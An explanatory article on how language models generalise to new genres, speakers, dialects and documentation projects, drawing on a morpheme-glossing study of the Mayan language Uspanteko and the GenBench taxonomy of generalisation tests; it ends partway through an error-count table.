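# How language models generalise to unseen genres, speakers, dialects and documentation projects

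## What does it mean for a language model to meet unfamiliar data?

A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from text or transcribed speech and uses them to predict the next word, a missing word, or a label for a word in further text or transcripts. Its developers rarely control what material it will be used on. A speech recogniser that learned from news broadcasts may have to transcribe a farmer's voicemail. Researchers call a model's ability to handle material it did not learn from *generalisation*, and a difference between the data it learned from and the data it is later used on a *distribution shift*.

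Shifts of this kind cause problems for English software too, but they matter most for languages with few recordings. Ginn and Palmer (2023), in *Robust Generalization Strategies for Morpheme Glossing in an Endangered Language Documentation Context*, studied one of these, Uspanteko, a Mayan language of the Guatemalan highlands with an estimated 1,300 to 6,000 speakers. They note that existing collections for such languages are small and often cover only a few speakers and genres. A model trained on such a collection will soon have to process texts from a new genre, speaker or dialect, or from another team of linguists.

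### Training data, test data and the random split

A model learns from its training data. Researchers then test it on material they kept out of training, called test data, and compare its output with the right answers. The easiest way to get both sets is a random split, which means shuffling the whole collection and dividing it in two.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 400 papers on generalisation and describes random splits as the field's usual practice for decades. By that measure, progress was very fast. On GLUE, a well-known set of language-understanding tests, scores rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 less than a year later. Meanwhile, other researchers kept finding that models with excellent scores on random splits did worse on text from another genre, topic or group of people.

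If we shuffle the sentences of twenty folk tales before splitting them into training and test sets, the test sentences come from the same tales as the training sentences. The hero's name, the narrator's favourite phrases and the transcriber's spelling probably all appear in the training data. A high score is then good evidence that the model can handle more sentences from those tales, but almost no evidence either way about how well it would handle a phone call.

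*Findings of the SIGMORPHON 2023 Shared Task on Interlinear Glossing* (Ginn, Moeller and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in annotating small languages automatically. The organisers divided the sentences for most languages 80/10/10 into training, development (for tuning) and test data, but for Arapaho and Gitksan they held out whole texts. The Gitksan material came from three stories by three elders, so a system had to learn from one elder's story and annotate another's. In the Gitksan test story, 79.9% of the words had never occurred in training, compared with under 30% for most of the languages. Some of that gap is surely due to the small amount of Gitksan training data (261 words), but the figures do not show how much.

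### A sentence of Uspanteko

The competition's task was glossing, which makes it unusually easy to see the different ways that data can change. Linguists who document a language often write its sentences as interlinear glossed text, with a transcription, a label (or *gloss*) under each morpheme, and usually a translation below. Morphemes are the smallest units that carry meaning, such as a stem, a prefix or a suffix. English *cats* has two, *cat* and the plural *-s*.

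Ginn and Palmer give an Uspanteko sentence that means "They give us everything". The last row of the table is their model's gloss line.

| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Ti- | j- | ya' | -tq | -a' | juntiir |
| Gloss | INC- | E3S- | give | -PL | -ENF | everything |
| Model's target | INC | E3S | VT | PL | ENF | ADV |

The transcription line has two words, and the first is a verb in five pieces. *Ti-* is incompletive, meaning the action is unfinished. *j-* is the third person singular ergative, which marks a "he" or "she" who acts on something. The stem *ya'* means "give", and the plural *-tq* after it turns "he" or "she" into "they". The paper does not expand the label ENF on *-a'*, but it is probably Spanish *enfático*, "emphatic". The second word, *juntiir*, means "everything". The translation also includes "us", but no morpheme here has a label for it.

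Ginn and Palmer's companion paper, *Taxonomic Loss for Morphological Glossing of Low-Resource Languages* (2023), gives the usual order of morphemes in an Uspanteko verb as tense or aspect, person markers, root, voice and a final status ending. A model can use this order to narrow down what an unseen morpheme could be from the morphemes around it.

Ginn and Palmer give their model the transcription already split into morphemes, and the model assigns each morpheme one of 68 labels. They keep the list that short by replacing each stem's translation with its part of speech, so "give" becomes VT (transitive verb) and "everything" becomes ADV (adverb).

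Automatic glossing could help document endangered languages, which make up nearly half of the world's 7,000 or so. Some are now spoken by only part of one generation. Glossed text is raw material for their grammars, dictionaries and teaching books, but it is slow and expensive to produce, and many field recordings are never glossed, as Rice, von der Wense and Palmer (2025) point out in *Interdisciplinary Research in Conversation*.

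A program that proposed labels for a linguist to check could save a lot of time if the proposals were good. *Computational strategies for reducing annotation effort in language documentation* (Palmer, Moon and colleagues, 2009) tested this on Uspanteko with two linguists. The suggestions helped the linguist who was new to the language, but the one who knew it well found them distracting until the model improved. The sample was tiny, and an awkward menu in the software made the comparison less clear. Still, the result is consistent with *Automating Interlinear Glossing* (Palmer, 2026), which reports that very few linguists use language-processing systems of any kind.

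### Two things that can change

Probability gives a more exact way to talk about "data of another kind". Write *x* for an input, such as a sentence to gloss, and *y* for the output that belongs with it, the labels. A data distribution, p(x, y), gives the chance of drawing each pair of input and output from the kind of data in question. It splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x)

The first factor, p(x), is how often each input occurs. The second, p(y|x), is how likely each output is to be correct for a given input. Hupkes and colleagues describe p(y|x) as the factor that defines the task.

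For simplicity, the input x here is a single morpheme. In the sentences that Palmer and colleagues print, Uspanteko *in* is sometimes a prefix for "I" or "my", labelled E1S, and sometimes a separate pronoun, labelled PRON. In an example with invented numbers, *in* makes up 2% of the morphemes in a set of folk tales, and E1S is the right label 90% of the time. The pair (*in*, E1S) then has probability 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. When people talk about their own lives, "I" and "my" are very common, so *in* might rise to 6% with the labels in the same proportion. The pair's probability would triple to 0.054, entirely because p(x) changed.

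Next, suppose that a second team glosses the original folk tales and writes 1sgA wherever the first team wrote E1S. The text of the tales is the same, so p(x) is unchanged. But the probability of E1S given *in* drops to zero, and a model that learned from the first team will be wrong every time it writes E1S, even though its grammatical analysis is sound.

Test data are *in-distribution* if they come from the same p(x, y) as the training data and *out-of-distribution* if they do not. Hupkes and colleagues name the kinds of shift according to whether p(x), p(y|x) or both change. Researchers cannot observe p(x, y) for a language directly, so they infer a shift from samples, often small ones, using signs such as a larger share of unknown words.

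### Genre, speaker, dialect, project

A genre is a kind of text or speech with its own purpose and form, such as a recipe or a wedding toast. A person who has read only recipes would expect a wedding toast to mention ingredients more often than it does.

Speakers differ even within a genre. Two sisters describing the same holiday will pick different words and focus on different days, and in a recording they will also differ in pitch, speed and how clearly they speak.

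A dialect is a variety of a language that a region or social group shares, with its own sounds, words and grammar. For example, a Glaswegian may say "wee" where a Londoner would say "little". An unfamiliar dialect is hard to separate from an unfamiliar speaker, because everyone who speaks a dialect is also an individual.

A documentation project is an effort to record, transcribe and annotate a language. Two projects can work from the same speech and still differ in their abbreviations, their spelling and their decisions about what to write down. The Uspanteko texts come from a project by OKMA, a group that documents Mayan languages. ELDP's archive page *Two Mayan Languages* lists Spanish as the language of translation for everything in an OKMA collection on Uspanteko and its relative Sakapulteko. A team that worked in English would have glossed *ya'* as "give" instead of using a Spanish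 verb, and this choice of language alone would change nearly every stem label in its corpus.

Annotations are hard to keep consistent even within one project. When Palmer and colleagues cleaned up the OKMA annotations, they found six spellings of the label for the third person singular ergative, including E3S and e3s followed by a full stop. Their list of labels grew to over 200 before they cut it to 69.

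These differences seldom occur separately. A new project usually means new speakers, quite possibly from another village with its own dialect, and the team may collect songs where the last one collected stories. For example, Ginn and Palmer used 27 texts by 17 speakers from the Uspanteko corpus. They trained on stories and histories and tested on personal anecdotes and advice, and only one speaker had documents in both sets. Their test of new genres is therefore almost entirely a test of new speakers as well. This may have been hard to avoid. Palmer and colleagues counted only one advice text among the corpus's glossed texts, so the effect of that genre can't be separated from the effect of its speaker.

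### Pretraining and finetuning

Most current models learn in at least two stages, so it matters which stage's training data the unfamiliar data differs from. In *pretraining*, a model learns general patterns from plain text without human labels, typically by predicting words hidden from it. In *finetuning*, it continues to learn from a smaller set of examples for one particular job.

Ginn and Palmer found no existing model for Uspanteko, so they pretrained and finetuned their own, using the same stories and histories for both stages. In pretraining, they picked 15% of the morphemes at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to guess the originals from the context on both sides. They then finetuned it to output gloss labels. The network was small by modern standards, with three layers of 100 units each, because a larger one tends to memorise such a small corpus. Anything outside those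 stories and histories was new to the model at both stages.

Language models are now usually trained in more than one stage, so a dialect that is absent from the last stage might have been present in an earlier one. In *Massively Multilingual Joint Segmentation and Glossing*, Ginn, Tjuatja and colleagues (2026) built PolyGloss from ByT5, a model already pretrained on text in many languages, by training it further on about 340,000 glossed examples from a corpus that covers 2,077 languages. PolyGloss is the current state of the art in automated glossing, according to *GlossAssist* (2026). The problem is worse for large commercial models, because the companies seldom publish their training data and outsiders cannot check whether a supposedly new text is new to the model.

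### How to keep score

*Accuracy*, the simplest measure, is the number of correct labels divided by the total number of labels. If a model gets five of the six labels in "They give us everything" right, its accuracy is 5/6, or 83%.

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and it needs no gloss labels. The model assigns a probability to each word or morpheme that actually occurs. Multiply the N probabilities together, take the Nth root, and turn the result upside down:

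perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

For three words with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. This means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Hupkes and colleagues report that perplexity per word on a standard corpus of English fell from well above 100 in the mid-1990s to 20.5 in 2020. Ginn and Palmer used perplexity to check that their two groups of texts differed, and got 77.78 for unseen stories and histories and 94.03 for anecdotes and advice.

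A plain language model's perplexity on unlabelled text mostly measures p(x). It would be the same despite the second team's 1sgA in the example above, because the text is unchanged. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into units, so figures from different models are not comparable. Within one model, it can be very informative. For PolyGloss, perplexity on a language's validation data correlates closely with glossing errors across languages (r² = 0.951), so it could be used to warn users off languages where the output will be bad. That correlation does not show whether perplexity would work as well across genres or speakers of one language.

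Accuracy works only when the output has the right number of items. Speech recognisers often drop or add words, so speech researchers use the *word error rate*, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct text, divided by the number of words in the correct text. If someone says "they give us everything" and the recogniser writes "they gave everything", correcting the output takes one substitution and one insertion, so the word error rate is 2/4, or 0.5.

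The *morpheme error rate* is calculated in the same way, but on glosses. Suppose a system misses the *j-* in the Uspanteko sentence and outputs INC VT PL ENF for the first word and ADV for the second. Ginn, Tjuatja and colleagues count the separator between words as an item, so the correct sequence has seven items. Only one is missing and the rest are right, so the error rate is 1/7, or about 0.14.

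The same output scores far worse on accuracy. Under the rules of the 2023 competition, the scorer pads the short word at its end and then compares position by position. VT sits where E3S should be, PL where VT should be, and so on to the end of the word. Only INC and ADV match, which gives two out of six, or 33%. An error rate can also exceed 1, because an output with many extra items can need more edits than the correct answer has items.

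Scores on different measures therefore can't be compared directly, even for one language. PolyGloss has a morpheme error rate of 0.160 on Uspanteko, and the small 2023 model had an accuracy of 84.5% on familiar genres. These scores are similar, but PolyGloss, which came three years later, does a harder task. It starts from unsegmented text, so it has to find the morphemes, and it translates the stems, while the older model only labelled their part of speech. The test sentences are also different.

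### Where the four kinds come from

Genre is the only shift that Ginn and Palmer set out to measure. In the paper's closing paragraph on limitations, they name the other three as further types of out-of-distribution data: data from other speakers or communities, from other dialects and from different documentation projects. An earlier passage lists speakers, dialects and time period. The four are therefore a practical list from two researchers who know the work. Nobody derived them from a theory or showed that they are complete, and the later list omits time period, which is also a good candidate.

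Genre, speaker and dialect describe how people talk, whether or not linguists record them. But a documentation project is a team with its own spelling system and list of labels, so the correct answer for the same sentence can differ between projects.

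## How does the GenBench taxonomy classify tests of generalisation?

Researchers have tested language models on many other kinds of unfamiliar data. Some have trained a model on short sentences and tested it on long ones, or trained it on English and tested it on Japanese. In the five years before Hupkes and colleagues wrote their review, more than 1,200 papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, mentioned generalisation in the title or abstract. These researchers meant different things by the word and set up their experiments differently, so it was hard to tell how their results related.

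The GenBench project tries to organise this work. Dieuwke Hupkes leads it, and its taxonomy of generalisation tests was its first result, according to the University of Amsterdam (2023). Hupkes and colleagues posted the taxonomy as a preprint in 2022, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in October 2023 as *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* (2023), where NLP stands for natural language processing.

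The taxonomy has five axes. Each axis is a question about an experiment, with a short list of possible answers in no particular order.

| Axis | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why run the test? | practical, cognitive, intrinsic, fairness and inclusivity |
| Generalisation type | Which ability is under test? | compositional, structural, cross-task, cross-lingual, cross-domain, robustness |
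| Shift type | Which probabilities differ between the data sets? | covariate, label, full, assumed, multiple |
| Shift source | How did the difference arise? | naturally occurring, partitioned natural data, generated shift, fully generated |
| Shift locus | Between which stages does the difference lie? | train–test, finetune train–test, pretrain–train, pretrain–test, multiple |

### Motivation

Suppose a team builds a sentiment classifier, which labels reviews as positive or negative, and tests it on reviews of products that came out after the training data was collected. If the team wants to know whether a shop could use the classifier next year, its motivation is *practical*. Practical studies look for the situations in which a model works, or for changes that would make it work in more of them.

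Some researchers with a *cognitive* motivation use humans as a standard for models, because humans learn from less data and easily combine familiar ideas in new ways. Others study models to form hypotheses about the human mind, without aiming to improve the models. Human behaviour is not always the right standard. Hupkes and colleagues point out that people are not especially good at generalising across languages, and that software already beats them at identifying a text's language.

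Researchers with an *intrinsic* motivation want to know whether a model has learned the intended task. If the classifier fails on reviews from another website, they conclude that it learned some pattern peculiar to the first site. This conclusion depends on what they expect of a model that has learned the task. Some expect it to handle new combinations of familiar parts, while others expect it to handle other data sets or even other tasks.

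Studies with a *fairness and inclusivity* motivation examine whether a model works for different groups of people, especially minorities. Hupkes and colleagues also include some research on efficiency in this category, since a model that needs less data is more useful for languages that have little of it.

One experiment can serve several of these purposes, so Hupkes and colleagues classified each one by the reason its researchers gave. That reason should affect the choice of data, but it often doesn't. More than 20% of the practically motivated studies they reviewed used artificially divided or entirely generated data, and it is unclear how much a developer could learn from those studies about real use.

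### Six types of generalisation

*Compositional* generalisation is the ability to recombine known elements and get the right output. A model that has learned the commands "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" should be able to carry out "jump twice". Researchers usually test this with tasks such as translation, where the input and output are clearly separate. In a plain language model, the input and output are both words from the same vocabulary, and Hupkes and colleagues leave open whether anyone can test compositionality properly in such a model.

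*Structural* generalisation concerns correct grammatical form, regardless of meaning. Psychologists have long tested it in children with made-up words. A child who learns that a creature is a "wug" and then talks about two "wugs" has formed a plural she has never heard. Researchers give models similar tests. They also remove a grammatical construction from the training data and check whether the model can handle it anyway.

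*Cross-task* generalisation is the ability of one model to do different tasks. Researchers have changed how they test it as the technology has changed. They used to train a model on several tasks at once and see whether each helped the others. Later they pretrained a model on plain text and finetuned it for each task. More recently they have described the task in a prompt, sometimes with a few examples, without training the model further.

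In a typical *cross-lingual* test, researchers take a model pretrained on many languages, finetune it on labelled English text, and test it in other languages. Multilingual BERT did well on such tests even in languages with other scripts, but it had systematic trouble with pairs of languages that order their words differently, such as English and Japanese.

*Cross-domain* generalisation is the ability to generalise from one domain to another. "Domain" has no precise definition, but Hupkes and colleagues use it for any collection of texts with its own topics or style. Their examples include genres, telephone calls, biomedical articles, and texts in Standard American English and African-American English. They also classify tests across time periods as cross-domain.

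*Robustness* is the ability to ignore accidental patterns in the training data. These patterns usually come from the way people collected the data and can be hard to spot. One example comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In popular data sets for this task, the second sentence often contained a negation when the right answer was "contradiction". Models could therefore find many of the answers without looking at the first sentence.

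Accidental patterns can also harm particular groups. Some programs for detecting toxic comments gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score because the word "gay" was common in the toxic comments they had learned from. Such a failure can be hard to see in the average accuracy. If a program correctly classifies 95% of 900 comments from one group and 50% of 100 comments from another, its overall accuracy is 90.5%. Some researchers therefore report the worst-group accuracy, which here is 50%.

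Scores on the usual test sets can also be misleading. Hupkes and colleagues cite work in which models scored much worse on fresh random splits than on the fixed split that researchers had used for years.

### Shift type

Either factor of p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) can differ between the training data (tr) and the test data (tst), which gives three kinds of shift:

| Shift | Inputs | Correct output for a given input |
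|---|---|---|
| Covariate | p(x_tst) ≠ p(x_tr) | p(y_tst\|x_tst) = p(y_tr\|x_tr) |
| Label | p(x_tst) = p(x_tr) | p(y_tst\|x_tst) ≠ p(y_tr\|x_tr) |
| Full | p(x_tst) ≠ p(x_tr) | p(y_tst\|x_tst) ≠ p(y_tr\|x_tr) |

The formulas apply equally to pretraining data and to any other pair of data sets in an experiment.

Under covariate shift, the test texts differ from the training texts, but any given text would still get the same label. One example is HANS, a test set for natural language inference with sentence pairs for which shortcuts give the wrong answer. For instance, "The judge laughed" doesn't follow from "The lawyer who met the judge laughed", although all its words occur in the longer sentence, so a model that relies on shared words will get this pair wrong. Such pairs are rare in ordinary training data, but the standard for labelling them is the same.

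Hupkes and colleagues call covariate shift the easiest kind of shift to handle without extra training or special processing, because what the model learned about correct answers still holds. The shift would not harm a model that had learned p(y|x) perfectly.

A small simulation in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) comes close to this ideal. The inputs were lists of ten random numbers, a simple formula produced the labels, and the model was a formula of the same form, so it could reproduce the labelling rule well. Changing the distribution of the inputs had little effect on its errors. Real language is harder because no model has the true formula for it, and a new kind of text is likely to contain words for which the training data gave little or no evidence. Covariate shift is therefore still difficult for language models, though easier than the other two shifts.

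The standard example of label shift is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software but praise in a review of mascara. Labels can also shift because annotators disagree, because usage changes over time, or because the task itself changes. The invented team that wrote 1sgA where its predecessors had written E1S also caused a label shift.

Label shift is awkward to use as a test because it is unclear what a good model should do when an input has one label in the training data and the opposite label in the test data. Researchers therefore mostly treat label shift as an obstacle to remove. They can finetune the model on examples with the changed labels, adding parameters if some labels were absent from the original training data. They can also add a *domain indicator*, which is text in the input that states the input's source.

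A set of reviews that all consist of the words "it doesn't run" can illustrate how an indicator works. The phrase is negative in a review of software but positive in a review of mascara. If 90% of the training reviews are about software and 10% are about mascara, and the test reviews have the opposite proportions, the probability that the phrase is negative is 0.9 in training and 0.1 in testing. This is a pure label shift, because the input never varies. A model that learned to always answer "negative" would classify 90% of the training reviews correctly, but only 10% of the test reviews.

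If each review starts with the product, there are two inputs, "software: it doesn't run" and "mascara: it doesn't run", and each has the same correct label in the training and test sets. Only their frequencies differ, so the label shift becomes a covariate shift. A model that learned from the few mascara reviews in training could label every test review correctly. If each product made up the same share of both sets, there would be no shift.

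But the model does need some mascara reviews to learn from. Without them, the change would still count as a covariate shift, but the model would have no evidence of how the word "mascara" affects the meaning.

Prompts also remove conflicts between labels when the task changes. The sentence "You people never learn" might need the label "negative" in one task and "toxic" in another. If the prompt for the second task includes the question "Is this comment toxic?", the two tasks have different inputs, so their labels no longer conflict.

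Under full shift, both factors change. This can happen in language modelling, where the inputs and outputs are words from the same texts, so different texts change both. It also happens when a translation model is given a new pair of languages. A more unusual case in the review is a study that pretrained a model on music to see whether this affected how it then learned language. Full shift is a big change, but it doesn't have to involve contradictory labels. For example, Japanese sentences are absent from an English training set, so a model may be able to handle them without retraining.

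Two more labels cover studies that don't fit these formulas. *Multiple shifts* is for experiments that examine more than one shift, for example by comparing how several pretraining methods affect performance on a new domain after finetuning. *Assumed shift* is for studies that claim to test generalisation but neither check how the test data differ from the training data nor rely on earlier research that did. Some researchers think the difference is obvious from general knowledge of language. Others have no access to the training data, and some have access but don't analyse it. The GenBench team says on its website that it hopes this label will be temporary.

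Researchers cannot observe these probabilities directly, so by convention Hupkes and colleagues record a covariate shift when the domain changes and the task stays the same, unless the study specifies something else. They would normally record a covariate shift for a test that trains a model on software reviews and evaluates it on mascara reviews, even though the correct label for "it doesn't run" changes.

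In GenBench, "label shift" means a change in p(y|x). In much other work on machine learning, it means a change in p(y), how common each label is, while the inputs that go with each label stay the same. Suppose an epidemic raises the share of a clinic's patients who have flu from 5% to 50%. Flu causes the same symptoms as before, so this is label shift in the second sense. But fever becomes more common among the patients, and a patient with a fever is now more likely to have flu. Both p(x) and p(y|x) have changed, so in GenBench's terms this is a full shift. "Concept shift", the term in the title of *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, is a less ambiguous name for a change in p(y|x).

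### Shift source

A shift can come from the world or from the researchers. To describe this, Hupkes and colleagues begin with a *base distribution*, p(x_base, y_base, τ), which covers all the data in an experiment. The Greek letter τ (tau) is the property that the researchers care about, such as the length of a sentence. A partition rule, f, takes the value of τ for each example and returns true or false. It determines which examples belong in each set:

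p(x_tr, y_tr) = p(x_base, y_base | f_train(τ) = true)

p(x_tst, y_tst) = p(x_base, y_base | f_test(τ) = true)

Suppose researchers want to test whether a translation model can handle longer sentences than those it was trained on. They let τ be the number of words in a sentence. They define f_train as true when τ is at most 20, which puts the sentence in the training set, and f_test as true when τ is above 20, which puts it in the test set. The model is therefore given no sentences longer than 20 words before the test. A third rule, f_pretrain, can select pretraining data in the same way.

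The property can be something the text doesn't show, such as when a sentence was written or how quickly a particular model learned it.

The length split is an example of *partitioned natural data*. The researchers didn't write the sentences, but they chose the rule that divides them. With a *naturally occurring* shift, they control neither the data nor the rule, because they use collections that already differ, such as texts from two websites or two decades. In a *generated shift*, one set is natural and the other, usually the test set, was designed to have particular properties. In HANS, for example, models trained on ordinary sentence pairs are tested on pairs designed to make their shortcuts fail. When the data are *fully generated*, often from templates or a small artificial grammar, researchers control both the base distribution and the rule.

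More control makes it easier to find the cause of a failure. If a model does badly on long sentences from the same collection, length is an obvious possible cause, although long sentences may also have more complicated grammar. Two websites differ in so many ways that it may be impossible to tell which difference caused a failure, but a test on two websites is much closer to how people use models. Hupkes and colleagues knew of very few studies that compared results across sources, so it is unclear how well scores on artificial data predict performance on natural text.

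### Shift locus

A model's parameters are the numbers inside it that change as it learns. Pretraining starts from initial parameters θ₀ and produces θ̂. Training or finetuning starts from θ̂ and produces the final parameters θ*, which the model uses in the test. Hupkes and colleagues write the three steps as probability distributions:

Pretraining: p(θ̂ | X_ptr, Y_ptr, φ_pr, θ₀)

Training or finetuning: p(θ* | X_tr, Y_tr, φ_tr, θ̂)

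Testing: p(Y_tst | X_tst, θ*)

X and Y are the sets of inputs and outputs at each stage, and φ is the settings the developers choose, such as how fast the model learns. The pretraining sets are empty if the model has no pretraining, and the training sets are empty if a pretrained model is prompted without further training.

The locus is the place in this sequence where the data change, and it determines which of the steps a test can evaluate.

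| Locus | Where the data differ | What the test evaluates |
|---|---|---|
| Train–test | between training and test data | one trained model, or the training procedure |
| Finetune train–test | between finetuning and test data | mostly the finetuning procedure |
| Pretrain–train | between pretraining data and later training data | the pretraining procedure |
| Pretrain–test | between pretraining and test data | usually a pretrained model without further training |
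| Multiple | between pretraining and training data, and again between training and test data | every stage at once |

Researchers who download one finished model and try it on unusual sentences learn about that model. To learn which training procedure gives better generalisation, they can train several models with different designs or amounts of data and compare them. Researchers often test a single pretrained model directly, but rarely a single finetuned one.

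The pretrain–train locus applies only if the finetuning and test data are split at random. Suppose a team pretrains a model on news, finetunes it on a random sample of one hospital's medical records, and tests it on the rest. The only shift is between news and medicine, so the test shows whether pretraining on news gave the model a useful start. If the test records came from another hospital that writes its records differently, there would also be a shift between finetuning and testing, and the locus would be multiple.

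The pretrain–test locus also includes models whose finetuning data resemble their pretraining data but whose test data do not. In most cases, though, researchers prompt the model without finetuning it. They seldom examine how the test data relate to the pretraining data.

### What researchers test

Hupkes and colleagues used the five axes to classify existing research. They searched the ACL Anthology for papers whose title or abstract contained "generalise" or "generalisation", in British or American spelling. They then removed papers that generalised a method instead of testing a model, or that used random splits. They also excluded studies that combined text with another medium, such as images, and studies of a model's internal representations rather than its behaviour.

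One person labelled each paper on all five axes and a second person checked the labels. If they couldn't agree, they brought in a third. Papers with several kinds of experiment got several entries, so the preprint's 449 papers yielded 619 experiments. *A taxonomy and review of generalization research in NLP* raises the count to over 700. The percentages below are from the preprint and may be slightly different for the larger set.

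Practical motivations were by far the most common, while fairness accounted for only 3%, or about 19 experiments. Cross-domain tests made up more than 30%, followed by robustness, cross-task and compositional tests. Structural and cross-lingual tests were the rarest. Some of these low figures may be due to the search, because researchers who study fairness may not use the word "generalisation" and those who work across languages often write "transfer" instead. Hupkes and colleagues accept this but suspect that the field's focus on English also contributes to the shortage of cross-lingual tests.

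The vast majority of experiments tested covariate shift. Almost half used naturally occurring shifts, and only 11% (about 68) used fully generated data. In most experiments, the shift tested was between training or finetuning data and test data. Few tested for shifts at more than one stage, although many of the models had been trained in several stages.

Assumed shifts were surprisingly common, mostly at the pretrain–test locus, and their share had risen over the previous few years. Hupkes and colleagues think the main cause is the growing use of huge training collections that are hard to analyse and often secret, and they see the trend as a step in the wrong direction.

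Some combinations of answers were much more common than others. Compositional tests mostly used fully generated data, which researchers hardly ever used for robustness, cross-task or cross-lingual tests. GenBench's interactive charts show that structural tests mostly had a cognitive motivation and were never motivated by fairness. Compositional tests most often had a practical motivation, even though Hupkes and colleagues knew of little evidence that more compositional models do better on natural language tasks.

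These figures describe what researchers chose to test, not how well the models did. They also don't measure how common random splits still were, because Hupkes and colleagues discarded papers that used them. The preprint dates from 2022, so the mix of experiments has probably changed since.

### The evaluation card

Hupkes and colleagues designed an *evaluation card* so that other researchers could classify their own experiments. The card is a small grid showing the five axes and their possible answers, which researchers print in their paper or its appendix. They give each experiment its own symbol, such as a circle or a triangle, and put it under one answer on each axis. A tool on the project's website produces the grid from a form with tick boxes.

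Suppose a team trains a sentiment classifier from scratch on software reviews and tests it on mascara reviews to find out whether it would work for new products. Most of the GenBench card is easy to fill in. The motivation is practical, the type is cross-domain, the source is naturally occurring and the locus is train–test. The shift type depends on what the team is studying. Covariate shift is the default, but label shift would be the better answer if the experiment was about phrases such as "it doesn't run", which are negative in software reviews but positive in mascara reviews.

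In the review, Hupkes and colleagues put every experiment with several shifts into the single category "multiple", but on the card researchers can mark each shift separately. One sample experiment has a covariate shift between the finetuning and test data, which are in different languages, and a label shift between pretraining and finetuning.

The card does not record how large a shift is. An experiment that moves from one newspaper to another could have the same five answers as one that moves from newspapers to text messages. Hupkes and colleagues list this as a limitation of the taxonomy and suggest that a later version could reflect the difficulty of a shift.

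### Workshops and later use

GenBench held its first workshop in Singapore in December 2023, at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. On the workshop page, the organisers invited ordinary papers and entries to a *collaborative benchmarking task*, where researchers could submit new data sets, new splits of old ones, or tasks for models to do from a prompt. The organisers planned to put the best tests on a shared platform with a leaderboard, and they wanted a wide community, rather than a single group, to choose the tests.

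A second workshop followed in Miami in November 2024. GenBench (2024) lists 11 papers in the main track, 9 extended abstracts and only 2 papers for the benchmarking task, which was limited to large language models that year. The papers included a test of whether models can reason about people who use newly coined pronouns, and a study of how models interpret unfamiliar adjective-noun pairs.

The project seems to have been much less active since then. The latest news item on GenBench's home page is from July 2024. The ACL Anthology's page *The workshop on generalisation (benchmarking) in NLP (GenBench)* lists only the 2023 and 2024 volumes, with 19 and 14 papers. The 14 probably include the front matter, since the organisers accepted 13 papers for publication in full.

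Other researchers use the taxonomy's terms. For example, *Model interpretability enhances domain generalization in the case of textual complexity modeling* studies programs that judge how complex a text is, and adopts the taxonomy's definitions of covariate, label and full shift and three of its generalisation types.

The card has probably had less success. In December 2025, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Eval Factsheets* that evaluation methods still lacked systematic documentation standards, and proposed their own questionnaire. They work at Meta, which also employed Hupkes at the time of the second workshop, and would surely have described the situation differently if the GenBench card had become routine.

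A month earlier, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, had proposed another card, for developers to publish with each new model. Their discussion of existing standards covers four schemes but not GenBench's. An EvalCard lists the media and languages on which the developers tested a model, its scores for various abilities, and its results on safety tests. The sample card for OLMo 2, an openly available model, lists a score of 61.3 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge.

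The EvalCard has no entry for how the test data differ from the training data, which is the main subject of the GenBench card. Dhar and colleagues have a practical reason to concentrate on results, because companies may be unwilling to reveal details of their training data but can always publish scores. However, a reader of the card couldn't tell whether a score of 61.3 came from a model that had already seen many of the questions or from one that had seen none.

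Hupkes and colleagues raised the possibility that generalisation hardly matters for the largest models, because their training data are so vast that almost anything a user types in English will resemble something in them. They did not judge whether this is true. They asked only that researchers who believe their model doesn't need to generalise say so and explain why.

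## What happens when a model meets a new genre?

Ginn and Palmer trained an automatic glossing model for Uspanteko on stories and histories and tested it on personal anecdotes and advice. To their knowledge, this was the first test of how well such models generalise.

### A neural model and a lookup

Ginn and Palmer grouped stories with histories because they expected the two to have similar grammar and vocabulary. Both are mostly about other people, whereas anecdotes are about the speaker and advice is about the listener, so these two new genres should contain more words for "I" and "you".

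They randomly split the sentences from the stories and histories into 5,049 for training and 2,128 for evaluation. They took two more sets of 2,128 sentences from the anecdotes and advice, one for developing their methods and one for a final test.

They compared their neural model with two much simpler methods. A *lookup* gives each morpheme the label it had most often in the training data. A *random choice* picks at random from the labels the morpheme had there.

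| Method | Accuracy on stories and histories | Accuracy on anecdotes and advice | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 44.4% | 40.6% | 3.8 |
| Lookup | 85.0% | 74.2% | 10.8 |
| Neural model | 84.5% | 74.6% | 9.9 |

A linguist checking the neural model's labels would have to correct about one in four in the new genres, but fewer than one in six in the familiar ones.

The lookup doesn't use the rest of the sentence, yet it did about as well as the neural model. The neural model led by 0.4 points on the new genres, or about 55 of 13,818 morphemes, which may well be chance.

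The poor score of the random choice also implies that ambiguity is common in this corpus, although one label is usually much more frequent than the others. If most morphemes in the texts had had only one label in training, picking at random would have worked nearly as well as the lookup.

Perplexity was about 21% higher on the new genres than on unseen sentences from the familiar ones. Ginn and Palmer take this as evidence that the contexts and labelling in the new texts were still fairly similar to those in the training texts. This is reasonable evidence about the contexts but not about the labelling, because perplexity was measured on unlabelled text.

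### Known morphemes caused most of the loss

Ginn and Palmer counted the errors of a slightly better version of the model, which scored 84.6% on the familiar genres and 75.1% on the new ones. They separately counted unknown morphemes, which never occurred in the training data. The figures for known morphemes in this table follow from their counts by subtraction.

| | Stories and histories | Anecdotes and advice |
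|---|---|---|
| All morphemes | 12,388 | 13,818 |
| Unknown morphemes | 527 (4.3% of all) | 1,322 (9.6% of all) |
| Errors on unknown morphemes | 376 (71.3% of them) | 854 (64.6% of them) |
| Known morphemes | 11,861 | 12,496 |
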